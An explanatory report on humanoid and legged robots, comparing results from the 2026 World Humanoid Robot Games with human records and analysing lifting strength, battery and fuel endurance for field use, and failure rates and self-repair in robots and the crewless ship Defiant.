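The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026, drew 2,056 robots from 666 teams, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*. The table compares the winning results reported by Global Times (2026) with those of the first Games a year earlier. The human marks for the two jumps are unofficial because major athletics championships no longer include standing jumps.

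| Event | 2025 Games | 2026 Games | Human best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | about 1.9 m |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | about 3.7 m |

Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won the 100 metres. Lightning, a robot from the phone company Honor, ran 9.47 seconds in a heat, according to BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026). The races were public, foreign journalists covered them, and robots from two makers beat Usain Bolt's time, so there is little reason to doubt that humanoids can now outsprint people on a flat indoor track.

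The robots' lead was largest in the longest race. The best human runners average 10.4 m/s over 100 metres, 9.3 over 400 and 7.3 over 1,500, because their muscles tire. The winning robots averaged 11.6, 10.5 and 10.6 m/s. They ran 1,500 metres slightly faster than they ran 400, so they showed no sign of slowing within two and a half minutes.

The high jump took a great deal of power. If the robot's centre of mass began a metre above the ground and rose at least to the height of the bar, the robot must have left the ground at nearly 7 m/s. If it pushed off over 40 centimetres, it needed more than 200 watts per kilogram of body mass for about a tenth of a second. Few human muscles can produce that much power even per kilogram of muscle.

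Sources disagree about which robot made the jump. Global Times credits Tianzhuo, while People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) credits Tiangong Ultra. If Global Times is right, the best jumper and the best sprinter were different robots.

The robots were much worse at nearly everything after the finish line. BGR reports that the sprinters couldn't stop, ran into a padded wall at full speed and then needed help from people. Some robots tripped and broke into pieces, some caught fire, and people carried some away on stretchers, according to Boston 25 News (2026). One fell and caught fire after finishing its 100-metre heat. The cause isn't public, but a damaged battery is an obvious possibility because it can release its energy very quickly.

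The relay also went badly. Only one team completed the 4 × 100 metres, taking 4 minutes 11.44 seconds in the final. Four robots running at the winning speed of the individual race would have taken about 35 seconds. A team member told Global Times that passing the baton was one of the biggest challenges, because the track was only 2.1 metres wide and large robots could easily collide if they followed preset paths at speed.

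The winning robot in a humanoid weightlifting contest started with 15 kilograms and finished with 16, according to TechNode's *Chinese humanoid robot team wins first weightlifting title after lifting 16kg* (2026). Most healthy adults could lift more. However, the result may understate what humanoids can do, since TechNode gives neither the robot's size nor the rules of the lift.

### Why a fast robot can be weak

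Running and lifting make different demands on a robot's joints. A running robot's legs push almost straight down, so the force passes close to the knee and hip, and those joints need less torque than one would expect. The motors also work in short bursts, with lower effort in between. A lifting robot holds the load away from its body and can't let go to cool its motors.

A running robot can also use the momentum of its limbs to supplement its motors. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a four-legged robot running at 10 m/s. At one point in each stride, the thigh has to switch from swinging backwards to swinging forwards, which takes about 250 N·m at the hip, or 2.5 times the motor's peak torque. The motor can manage this because the other moving limbs pull on the trunk, which pulls the thigh in the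 right direction.

Tao and colleagues found that as the robot ran faster, the motor supplied a smaller share of the forces at the hip, although its torque still rose. A robot standing still with a barbell gets no help from the motion of its limbs, so its motors have to balance the whole weight.

A design that helps a robot sprint also makes it worse at lifting. Stronger arms are heavier, and the robot would have to accelerate and swing that extra weight as it runs. Picking up a barbell also shifts the robot's centre of mass, so the software has to balance what is in effect a different body.

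The makers also had good reasons to work on sprinting. The 100 metres was in its second year and attracted a lot of publicity, whereas 2026 was the first year with a weightlifting title. The best 100-metre time fell by 60% between the first and second Games. Lifting may improve as quickly once teams take it seriously, so a poor result in the event's first year is weak evidence about what is physically possible.

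### Machines that can lift

Boston Dynamics unveiled the production version of its electric Atlas in January 2026. The company rates the robot, which weighs about 90 kilograms, to lift 50 kilograms briefly and 30 for sustained work. The lower sustained rating is consistent with heat setting the limit, because cutting the torque by 40% cuts the heat by almost two-thirds. The higher rating is three times the winning lift in Beijing, but a quarter of the 200 kilograms that would count as superhuman for a robot of this size. A fit 90-kilogram man can learn to lift 180 kilograms off the floor.

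Much bigger machines can lift far more. A 20-tonne excavator can lift several tonnes with its arm partly extended. LS3, a hydraulic walking robot roughly the size of a horse, could carry about 180 kilograms over rough country. Boston Dynamics built it for the US military in the early 2010s.

Suppose a 100-kilogram robot bends over to lift a 200-kilogram barbell 30 centimetres in front of its hips. Holding up the barbell and its own upper body would take about 690 N·m of torque, or about 350 N·m at each hip. Several actuators in Burden's data reach or come close to 100 N·m per kilogram, and at that ratio each hip would need a 3.5-kilogram actuator. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the centre that developed Tiangong Ultra, told People's Daily that its robots used 300 N·m joints in 2025 and that stronger ones have since spread through the industry. The hips of a sprinting robot may therefore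 already be nearly strong enough for a short lift.

The rest of the body would be harder. The back, shoulders, wrists and fingers would all have to hold the same 200 kilograms. LinkerBot, a Beijing company, claims that its 370-gram robot hand can support 50 kilograms, so two of them would hold only half the load. The robot would also have to stay upright with twice its own weight in front of it. These engineering problems are difficult, but none requires new physics.

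A larger robot would make some of this easier. Oke, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots*, surveyed 50 legged robots and found that the mass of two-legged ones rises roughly with the square of leg length. They also simulated two simple walking robots at many sizes. Walking speed rose with the square root of leg length, and the torque needed for walking rose with mass times leg length. Doubling the leg length would therefore make a robot about 1.4 times as fast and four times as heavy, and walking would take eight times the torque. According to earlier studies they cite, the torque motors can produce grows at least that fast with size. Each simulated robot had only one motor, so these rules may not hold for a sprinting humanoid. A robot twice the height of a man would also be too big for stairwells and corridors, and humanoids appeal to armies because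 they can use such spaces.

Leg length explains little of the progress in Beijing either. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres to 1.05 metres before the Games. By the square-root rule, the longer legs would make it only about 5% faster.

### Were the parts ever the problem?

In 2024 Burden and colleagues could still assume that robots ran worse than animals. They compared the power supply, frame, actuators, sensors and control systems of both, and found that with few exceptions the engineered parts were as good or better. The exceptions were that fat stores about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as batteries, muscles have more torque than motors with few or no gears, and animals have far more touch sensors and nerve connections.

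They argued that these exceptions didn't explain most of the gap. They imagined a runner that combined the best parts of animals and robots, with muscles, a carbon-fibre skeleton and fast electronic signals. They suspected that even a simulation of it, with unbreakable limbs and perfect sensing, would be less agile and robust than a real animal. They concluded by elimination that the main difficulty was integrating the parts.

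This argument is weaker because nobody ran the simulation. It also depends on having compared the right properties of each part. Burden conceded in a later commentary, *Why can animals outrun robots?* (2024), that the usual measurements of parts evidently fail to predict how well the whole machine runs. He also conceded that animals win at one narrow task, running as far as possible without refuelling, because fat is a better store of energy.

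If the argument is right, robots should have been able to get much faster without any new kind of part, and that is broadly what happened. Tiangong Ultra still runs on batteries and electric joints, and Han said that no single component was responsible for the improvement. He credited stronger joints, batteries that release energy faster, lighter materials and better control software. But that means the parts and their integration improved in the same year, and Han also said that hardware largely determines how well a robot performs. No team has published a test that changes either the parts or their integration while keeping the other fixed, so we can't tell from the sprint times how much each contributed.

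Tao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used their analysis of limb momentum to choose the hardware and movements of BP2, a 36-kilogram, four-legged robot. It reached 10.74 m/s outdoors and ran 100 metres in 12.2 seconds, even though its hip motors alone would have been far too weak. This supports the argument about integration, although some of the researchers work for the company that makes the robot. Their claim that BP2 was the first legged robot to exceed 10 m/s is also doubtful, because Tiangong Ultra averaged more than that in August.

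BP2 is still slow compared with animals of its weight. A 36-kilogram mammal would be expected to reach about 16.6 m/s, based on the curve that Tao and colleagues use for running mammals. People are unusually slow for their size, so a robot can be faster than Usain Bolt but slower than a large dog.

Burden and colleagues judged how well robots and animals run by range, agility and robustness as well as speed. Robustness included coping with rough ground, heavy loads and damage. Kaushik Jayaram, one of the colleagues, said in CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* (2024) that designing a robot for forward speed may make it worse at turning. The sprinters in Beijing are an extreme case because they couldn't stop.

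Burden's commentary may explain why. He wrote that once engineers know how someone will measure their machine, they can use every tool they have to improve that one number. A 100-metre race has a very clear measure, the time to the finish line, so a team gains nothing by teaching its robot to brake afterwards. Nobody has an equally clear measure of how well a robot crosses rubble with a load on its back.

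## How long can a robot run before it needs energy?

Current humanoid robots typically run for two to five hours on one battery. Battery size hardly matters for a 100-metre sprint, which uses very little energy, but it matters a great deal over a day of walking, because the robot has to carry its energy store. To walk for three days, a robot would need a far better battery, a tank of fuel or regular resupply.

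### Specific energy and cost of transport

Specific energy is the energy stored per kilogram of battery or fuel, in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg):

specific energy = energy stored ÷ mass of the store

Cost of transport measures how efficiently a machine or an animal moves:

cost of transport = power ÷ (mass × g × speed)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The result has no unit, and lower is better. The survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) gives 0.2 for people and more than 0.7 for current humanoids.

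Take an 80-kilogram robot that draws 500 watts while walking at 1.3 m/s, an ordinary human pace:

500 ÷ (80 × 9.81 × 1.3) ≈ 0.49

That is better than the survey's figure for humanoids, but it is plausible. Foundation's battery claims for its Phantom MK2, which is only slightly heavier, imply a draw of 500 to 750 watts.

With a 2 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery, the example robot could walk for four hours and cover about 19 kilometres. Walking for 72 hours would take 36 kWh. At 250 Wh/kg, a good figure for lithium-ion cells today, the cells would weigh 144 kilograms, nearly twice as much as the robot.

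Even this is too optimistic, because it leaves out the energy needed to carry the extra cells. At the same cost of transport and speed, carrying each kilogram of the robot, including its battery, takes 6.25 watts. A 250 Wh/kg cell would therefore run out after 40 hours even if it carried only its own weight, so no number of these cells could keep the robot walking for 72 hours.

Petrol and diesel hold about 12,000 Wh/kg. An engine and generator that turn 25% of this into electricity would deliver 3,000 Wh per kilogram of fuel, so 36 kWh would take about 12 kilograms. Small portable generators often convert only 15 to 20%, which would raise the fuel needed to 15 to 20 kilograms. The engine and generator might add another 10 to 15 kilograms, but the whole system would still weigh far less than the robot.

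Fuel cells combine hydrogen with oxygen from the air to make electricity directly, typically at around 50% efficiency. The 72-hour walk would take only about 2 kilograms of hydrogen, but a high-pressure tank for it would weigh around 40 kilograms. In *Hybrid Fuel Cells Power for Long Duration Robot Missions in Field Environments*, Thangavelautham, Gallardo and colleagues (2017) considered fuel cells attractive for robots because they are clean and quiet, but found them unreliable because their performance degrades. They proposed adding a battery to handle surges in demand, and simulated this arrangement for a small humanoid.

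### Better batteries

Solid-state cells have a solid instead of a liquid between their electrodes, which can allow electrodes that store more energy per kilogram. Alvarez (2026), in *Solid-state batteries incoming*, reports that the Chinese carmaker Geely claimed 500 Wh/kg in August, roughly double the figure for today's best lithium-ion cells. Geely, BYD and CATL plan small-scale production in 2027. CATL, the world's largest battery maker, has denied a rumour that it would start mass production that year, according to Notebookcheck. AutoTechInsight's *Chinese battery-cell makers plan solid-state battery trails from 2027* reports that other Chinese manufacturers expect commercial production between 2029 and 2032.

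Humanoids may get these cells before most cars do, since each robot needs only a small battery. Farasis Energy began shipping samples of all-solid-state cells to humanoid makers in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence, the "First Battlefield" for Solid-State Battery Commercialization*. EVE Energy has a 300 Wh/kg cell aimed partly at humanoids, but it stores only a fifth more energy per kilogram than the cells in the example.

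Higher figures need more caution. A cell from the startup Donut Lab reached 409 Wh/kg, but the Finnish research institute VTT, which tested the company's cells, did not determine whether it was solid-state. The company based its claim about the chemistry on a different cell, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. Welion, a Chinese developer, reports more than 800 Wh/kg in the laboratory. It already supplies semi-solid cells for carmaker Nio's 150 kWh pack, according to New Mobility News' *Solid-state batteries are moving steadily from lab to production line* (2025). But a laboratory figure for energy density doesn't establish how many charges a cell can survive or how quickly it can release energy.

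| Energy store | Usable Wh/kg | Mass for 36 kWh | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lithium-ion cells | 250 | 144 kg | On sale |
| EVE Energy's cell for humanoids | 300 | 120 kg | Company figure |
| Donut Lab's best cell | 409 | 88 kg | Tested; chemistry unconfirmed |
| Geely's solid-state cell | 500 | 72 kg | Company claim; pilot production due in 2027 |
| Welion's laboratory cell | 800 | 45 kg | Company claim |
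| Hydrogen and its tank, with a fuel cell at 50% | about 900 | about 40 kg, plus the fuel cell | On sale |
| Petrol or diesel, with an engine at 25% | about 3,000 | 12 kg, plus the engine | On sale |

These masses don't include the casing, wiring and cooling that a working battery needs, or account for the energy used to carry the store itself. Better cells would be very useful for shorter jobs. At Geely's figure, 8 kilograms of cells would keep the example robot walking for eight hours instead of four. For three days of walking, even cells like Welion's laboratory cell would weigh more than half as much as the robot.

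### Where the energy goes

A robot can also go farther by using less energy. Electric legs use more than wheels or tracks, partly because their motors lose energy as heat when producing high torque, even when the robot is standing still. *Spring-Brake! Handed Shearing Auxetics Improve Efficiency of Hopping and Standing* (2025) adds that electric legs recover little of the energy in each step.

*X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared walking with rolling on a 30.7-kilogram humanoid whose feet convert into wheels. Commanded to move at 1 m/s, the robot drew 173 watts walking and 111 watts rolling, about a third less. The paper reports costs of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) of 1.65 for walking and 0.32 for rolling. But the walking figure implies that the robot moved at only about 0.35 m/s, since 173 watts at 1 m/s would give 0.57, so the power readings are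 a safer comparison.

A lot of a robot's power goes to things other than movement. In one-minute trials, the humanoid in *Stay Seated* (2026) drew 111 watts standing still and 101 watts seated. Extrapolating from those readings, its 421 Wh battery would last about four hours in either position. Rolling power in the same tests rose only from 94 to 111 watts as the commanded speed went from 0.4 to 1 m/s. According to *Humanoid Factors* (2026), motors and onboard graphics processors account for most of a humanoid's power use. A robot that makes more of its own decisions may therefore need a bigger battery as well as better software.

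Better leg control can save some energy. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid with gravity tilted by up to five degrees, as if it were walking gently downhill, then removed the tilt. When they also trained it on human walking data, this cut the real robot's mechanical cost of transport by 16.3%. Without those data, the saving was 4.5%, which was within the variation between trials. Mechanical cost of transport excludes the energy used by the electronics and lost as heat in the motor coils, so the battery would probably last less than 16% longer.

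Much more efficient walking robots exist, but they do very little else. Ranger, built at Cornell University, reached a cost of transport of 0.19, according to *Zippy* (2025). It walked 65 kilometres on one charge in 2011, but it had no arms and couldn't climb stairs.

If the example robot matched human efficiency at 0.2, it would draw about 204 watts and need 14.7 kWh for 72 hours. At 500 Wh/kg, the cells would weigh about 29 kilograms. A battery-powered robot that walks for three days is therefore physically conceivable, but it would need cells that nobody yet mass-produces and an efficiency that no general-purpose humanoid has shown. If its electronics drew as much power as the standing humanoid did, they would use about half of the 204 watts.

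### How long current robots last

The best recent measurements come from a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, which weighs 16.2 kilograms. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) made it walk at 1 m/s with a 5-kilogram load until it stopped. With ordinary learned control software, it lasted 19 minutes before one of its motors overheated, with plenty of charge left in the battery. With new software, it lasted 174 minutes and covered 10 kilometres before the battery ran out.

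Motors take tens of minutes to heat up, but each training trial lasts a few seconds, so penalising high temperatures directly teaches the software very little. The researchers instead built a model of how heat flows through the robot. They used it to predict, from about a second of walking, the temperature at which each motor would eventually settle, and penalised the hottest predictions during training. The robot learned to walk on straighter legs, and its power draw fell from 244 to 142 watts.

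The ninefold improvement partly reflects a poor starting point. Unitree's own software kept an unloaded Go2 walking for about two hours before the robot overheated. Even with the new software, the hottest motor came within 14 °C of the shutdown temperature in a 26 °C room. Motor temperatures rise by roughly as much as the air temperature does, so the same walk on a 40 °C day would bring the hottest motor close to shutdown, even in the shade.

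Most other running times come from manufacturers, who choose the load, speed and surface. The table compares some of these times with the measurements by Ségas and colleagues.

| Robot | Type | Running time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, with 5 kg | Four-legged | 2 h 54 min | Measured on a flat indoor floor |
| Go2, unloaded | Four-legged | 3 h 13 min | Measured on stairs, ramps and flat stretches |
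| Unitree B2, with 20 kg | Four-legged | About 4 h | Company rating |
| UBTech Walker S2 | Humanoid | About 2 h walking | Company rating |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | Humanoid | About 4 h | Company rating |
| Figure 03 | Humanoid | About 5 h | Company rating |
| Milrem THeMIS, on its battery | Tracked | Up to 1.5 h | Company rating |
| Milrem THeMIS, with its diesel engine | Tracked | Up to 15 h | Company rating |

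Beijing's robot half-marathon in April 2026 was a much harder public test than a sprint. Honor's robot Lightning ran the 21.1 kilometres autonomously in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). That was almost seven minutes faster than the human record. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that the organisers had mapped the course beforehand, and that Lightning crashed into a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to stand it up again.

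It is unclear whether the team changed Lightning's battery during its winning run, because neither the city government nor Xinhua reports the number of swaps. The rules evidently allowed them. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains that a judge followed each robot in a golf cart and recorded its battery swaps. Tiangong Ultra, which won the 2025 race, needed three.

Lightning could plausibly have run the whole half-marathon on one battery. With a cost of transport of 0.7, a robot would use about 40 watt-hours per kilogram of its mass over that distance, so cells at 250 Wh/kg would make up about 16% of its mass. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that cooling was the bottleneck over long distances. Honor cooled Lightning's motors with circulating liquid. Even if Lightning didn't swap batteries, the race showed only that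 a robot built for running can last 50 minutes on a road.

### A soldier's day

The 24-hour requirement, which includes a 30-kilometre march, is a fairer test because soldiers don't walk for 72 hours without stopping. If the 80-kilogram robot carried a 20-kilogram load at the same cost of transport, it would draw 625 watts and take 6.4 hours to cover the distance, using 4 kWh. Standing guard for the remaining 17.6 hours at 110 watts would use another 1.9 kWh, for a total of 5.9 kWh.

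A soldier doing hard physical work needs about 4,000 kilocalories a day, or 4.65 kWh, so the robot's daily use of 5.9 kWh would be only about a quarter higher. The robot's energy supply would be much heavier, though, because storing 5.9 kWh takes 24 kilograms of cells at 250 Wh/kg, while a day's dry rations weigh one to two kilograms.

A designer could probably fit 24 kilograms of battery cells into an 80-kilogram robot, although this would leave less mass for strong joints. On good ground, present batteries could therefore power the robot for a day in the field on one charge. Mud or sand can double the energy needed for walking, and the cells would then weigh about 40 kilograms, half the robot's mass. No company has publicly shown a humanoid completing a day in the field on one charge.

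### Waiting and swapping batteries

A robot can last much longer if it is almost completely switched off most of the time. A 2 kWh battery would keep the example robot standing for about 18 hours at 111 watts but could power a 5-watt motion sensor and radio for more than two weeks. The robot would have to lie or sit with its motors unpowered, and it would see very little until the sensor woke its main computer. This suits an ambush or an occasional patrol better than carrying supplies or watching a road closely.

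Some humanoids can also change their own batteries. UBTech showed the Walker S2 doing this in 2025. The robot walks up to a rack and swaps a spent battery for a charged one in about three minutes. It carries two batteries, so one can power it during the swap. Boston Dynamics' production Atlas can also change its own batteries.

Swapping batteries makes the running time almost irrelevant in a factory, where the rack stays in a known place and mains electricity recharges the batteries. In the field, swapping ties the robot to a base. The example robot could walk at most about 9 kilometres from the rack before it had to turn back. If it walked around the clock, it would need six batteries a day, and a generator would burn about 4 kilograms of fuel to recharge them. A person or machine would have to deliver that fuel. The machine-gun robot at the Ukrainian crossroads also depended on a base,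 although people serviced it there.

### The noise of an engine

A robot that carries an engine could refuel in minutes and work far from any charger. The US military tried this with LS3, the horse-sized walking robot. Its petrol engine was supposed to let it carry several marines' packs for 32 kilometres in 24 hours without refuelling. Marines tried it in an exercise in Hawaii in 2014, but by the end of 2015 the Marine Corps had shelved it because its noise would give away marines' position. The Marines also tried Spot, a smaller, battery-powered robot that was much quieter but could carry only about 18 kilograms, a tenth of LS3's load.

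Engines also produce a lot of heat. An engine that supplies 500 watts of electricity at 25% efficiency gives off 1,500 watts of heat, and its hot exhaust is easy to spot with a thermal camera. Silencers and ducts that mix the exhaust with cool air can help, but they add mass and take up space.

THeMIS, the tracked robot in the table, avoids part of the problem by carrying both a diesel engine and a battery. It can drive a long way on diesel and then switch the engine off near the enemy. But it weighs about 1.6 tonnes, and an engine, generator, fuel tank and battery are much harder to fit into a machine the size of a person.

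### Sunlight and plutonium

Solar panels don't need fuel, but a walking robot is too small to collect much sunlight. Half a square metre of good panels would produce about half a kilowatt-hour on a sunny day, enough for roughly an hour's walking. Walking day and night takes 12 kilowatt-hours a day, and supplying that would require about 11 square metres of panels in strong sunshine. The robot could unfold panels whenever it rested, but it would have to stay out in the open while it recharged.

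Radioisotope generators turn the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity and can run for decades. The one on NASA's Perseverance rover weighs about 45 kilograms and initially produced about 110 watts, almost exactly what the humanoid in *Stay Seated* needed to stand still. The generator supplies about 2.4 watts per kilogram, but the example robot needs 6.25 watts to carry each kilogram at walking pace, so carrying the generator would take more power than it supplies. It could slowly charge a battery for short walks, but this kind of plutonium is scarce, and a hit on the robot could scatter it.

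Solar power works much better in the air. Zephyr, a solar aircraft developed by Airbus, stayed up for 67 days in 2025. It weighs about 75 kilograms, roughly as much as the example robot, and flies about 20 kilometres up, above the clouds. Solar cells on its wings, which span 25 metres, charge batteries for the night. But it is fragile and carries only a few kilograms of equipment. At sea, an uncrewed boat called a Saildrone sailed around Antarctica in 196 days in 2019, using wind for propulsion and sunlight for its electronics. The voyage also tested how long a machine can go without repairs.

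A boat floats without using energy and can be pushed by the wind, whereas a land robot must power all its own movement over mud, slopes and rubble, and a walking one must also hold itself up. Land robots also get far less sunlight than boats, because the safest places for them are under trees, in cellars and inside buildings. Along the Ukrainian front, a robot that spread out 11 square metres of solar panels to recharge would be an easy target for drones.

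## Can robots keep themselves working without human maintenance?

Some humanoids can already change their own batteries, which is the most frequent maintenance job. Inspection, cleaning and repair are harder. The amount of this work depends on how often a robot's many parts fail.

### How failures add up

Suppose a humanoid has 20 actuators, each with an MTBF of 10,000 hours, or a little over a year of continuous running. If the failure of any one of them stops the robot, the failure rates add up:

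20 × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1 failure per 500 hours

The robot's MTBF is therefore 500 hours, or about three weeks. Its chance of running for 30 days (720 hours) without a failure is e^(−720/500), or about 24%.

If machines can repair 90% of the failures, only one failure in ten ends the run. The mean time to a run-ending failure then rises to 5,000 hours, and the chance of lasting the month rises to 87%. Raising that chance to 90% would require repairing about 93% of failures.

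The robot could also tolerate failures instead of repairing them. If it could keep working with any one actuator broken and stopped only when a second failed, it would have a 59% chance of lasting the month without repairs.

These sums rest on several assumptions, most of them generous:

- Failures come at a constant rate. Real machines fail more often when they are new, and again once their bearings, gears and cables wear out.
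- Failures are independent. In practice, one fall or one leaking seal can break several joints at once.
- Repairs take no time, always leave the robot as good as new, and never run short of spares.
- Only actuators fail. Batteries, sensors, computers and software would all add to the failure rate, and so would an enemy.

The example robot is likely to have only one or two failures in the month, but nobody knows in advance which joint will fail, so a robot with eight kinds of actuator would need a spare of each. Boston Dynamics says that its production Atlas uses only two kinds, and that a technician can replace a limb in about five minutes.

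### How often robots break

The best-known failure data come from an earlier generation of robots. In *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, Carlson and Murphy (2003) followed 13 robots of seven models over two years. The robots averaged 8 hours between failures and were available for use less than half the time. Availability is usually the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the average repair time, so each failure must have put a robot out of action for more than 8 hours on average.

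Carlson's 2004 thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, combined 13 studies of robots in search and rescue and urban warfare. The mean time between failures (MTBF) was 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. In one study, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until someone repaired the robot. In two others, people could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field. If machines could make those field repairs, a robot with an 8-hour MTBF would run for an average of 24 hours before it needed a workshop.

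The table shows what these figures would mean for a day and a month of continuous running, assuming a constant failure rate.

| Robot | Mean time between failures | Chance of 24 hours without one | Chance of 30 days without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in Carlson and Murphy | 8 h | 5% | Practically zero |
| Highest figure in Carlson | 20 h | 30% | Practically zero |
| Example humanoid, no repair | 500 h | 95% | 24% |
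| Example humanoid, 90% of failures repaired | 5,000 h to a fatal failure | 99.5% | 87% |

In the 2003 study, the platform (the vehicle and its mechanical parts) accounted for 42% of field robots' failures and the control system for 29%. In the thesis, effectors, the parts with which a robot moves or handles things, were among the most common sources of physical failures. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) also drew on the search of the World Trade Center ruins, where robots had to work in rubble rather than on terrain chosen for them.

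The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) found that unmanned ground and air systems of the time needed many more technicians for repair and preventive maintenance than manned ones did.

Robots have improved a great deal since then, but it is hard to tell by how much because companies rarely publish failure rates. The fullest recent account of a humanoid at work comes from the American company Figure, whose Figure 02 robots spent about 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025, loading sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure claims they ran for over 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. That is about 125 ten-hour shifts, with engineers on hand and every night free for repairs.

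Figure reported that the forearm failed most often, because it packs motors, wiring and electronics for the wrist and hand into a small space. It did not publish an MTBF, but even five failures of any kind in 1,250 hours would mean an MTBF of 250 hours, half that of the example robot.

Another American company, Agility Robotics, announced in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. This figure also comes from the company, and it does not measure how often people had to help. Both robots worked indoors on level floors. The machine-gun robot in Ukraine, which people serviced every two days, is the more relevant comparison for an army.

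### A ship with nobody aboard

The most ambitious attempt to build a large machine that can go without maintenance is a ship. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the No Manning Required Ship programme (NOMARS) to build a vessel that would never have anyone aboard at sea. The American contractor Serco designed the resulting ship, the USX-1 Defiant, without bunks, a galley or passageways. It is 55 metres long and weighs about 240 tonnes unloaded.

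A ship's crew spends much of its time at sea fixing things. The crewless ship Defiant can't repair its engines, so its designers gave it enough spare capacity to keep working when equipment fails, which they call "graceful degradation". DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) sets a target that after one year at sea, with some equipment broken, the ship should still meet its full requirements at 15 knots or more. Several generators and large batteries share the electrical load, and the propellers sit in separate pods. When the ship returns, people replace whole modules using equipment that yacht yards already have.

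Suppose a ship's generators each have an MTBF of 20,000 hours and the ship must run for a year, or 8,760 hours. Each generator has a 65% chance of lasting the year. A ship that needs all four of its generators has a 17% chance of completing the year, while one that needs any two of the four has an 87% chance. These figures assume that the generators fail independently, but a tank of contaminated fuel could stop all four on the same day.

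Serco engineer Ryan Maatta gave the target as 90% reliability at sea for a year, according to Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant*. If he meant a 90% chance of going a year without a mission-ending failure, the ship as a whole must average about 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years, before such a failure.

The public results are still far from that. According to DARPA's running log of the trials, *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, Defiant made its first ocean passage in September 2025, covering more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to California in five days. It then docked and left harbour several times using its own navigation system and reached nearly 20 knots. It also tested refuelling with no one aboard, though the supplying ship had people on it and pumped water instead of fuel in case of a spill. By the end of the month, Defiant had sailed another 1,000 miles.

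Engineers then spent the winter making changes to improve the ship's reliability, and it returned to the water in February 2026. In late March it was undergoing acceptance trials of its navigation and machinery-control software. The log had no newer entry as of November 2026. DARPA had planned a three-month demonstration at sea, but the log records no voyage close to that long.

In May 2026 the supplier Hyliion said that the US Navy had picked Defiant as a candidate for testing four of Hyliion's 200-kilowatt generators (Marine Technology News, *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform for KARNO Core*, 2026). The original announcement refers only to plans, although Naval Technology describes the generators as if they were already part of the sea trials.

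In November another company, Arc, won an agreement to provide a new electrical system that would isolate faults and restart high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that used to require a technician. MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) puts the ship's time at sea without people at up to 90 days, while DARPA puts it at up to a year. The two figures could describe different things, such as a planned mission and a design limit, but neither has been shown at sea.

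DARPA built Defiant as an experiment, so this slow progress is not a sign of failure. But a ship is an easier case than a humanoid in one important respect, because it can carry twice as many engines as it needs. A humanoid can't carry a second set of joints, so it has to keep working with the ones it has or get them repaired.

### Walking on a broken leg

A robot can cope with some damage by changing how it moves. An injured dog can walk on three legs without understanding what is wrong with the fourth, and robots have been able to do something similar for 20 years.

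In the first well-known experiment, *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson had a four-legged robot work out the shape of its own body. The robot had eight motorised joints, and sensors that measured the joint angles and the tilt of its body. It moved at random, recorded the sensor readings, and generated several simulated bodies that could explain them. It then made the movement for which the simulations' predictions differed most, and discarded the simulations that had predicted badly. After 16 such movements, it used the best simulation to find a way of walking.

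The researchers then removed part of one leg. The sensor readings no longer matched the robot's model of itself, so, without being told what was missing, it revised the model and found another way to move forward. But it had to search for a new gait from scratch, which took a lot of computing.

Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret made the search much faster in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015) by doing most of it before the robot was damaged. They simulated an intact six-legged robot and stored about 13,000 gaits, each with its predicted speed. Some of these gaits hardly used one or more of the legs. When damage slowed the real robot, it tried the most promising stored gait and measured its actual speed. It then revised the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones, so one failed attempt could rule out hundreds of others. It stopped once it found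 a gait at least 90% as fast as the best speed still predicted for the rest.

After various kinds of damage, including the loss of a leg, the robot found a gait that worked in under two minutes. It did this without diagnosing the fault, so a robot using this method doesn't need a sensor on every part that might break.

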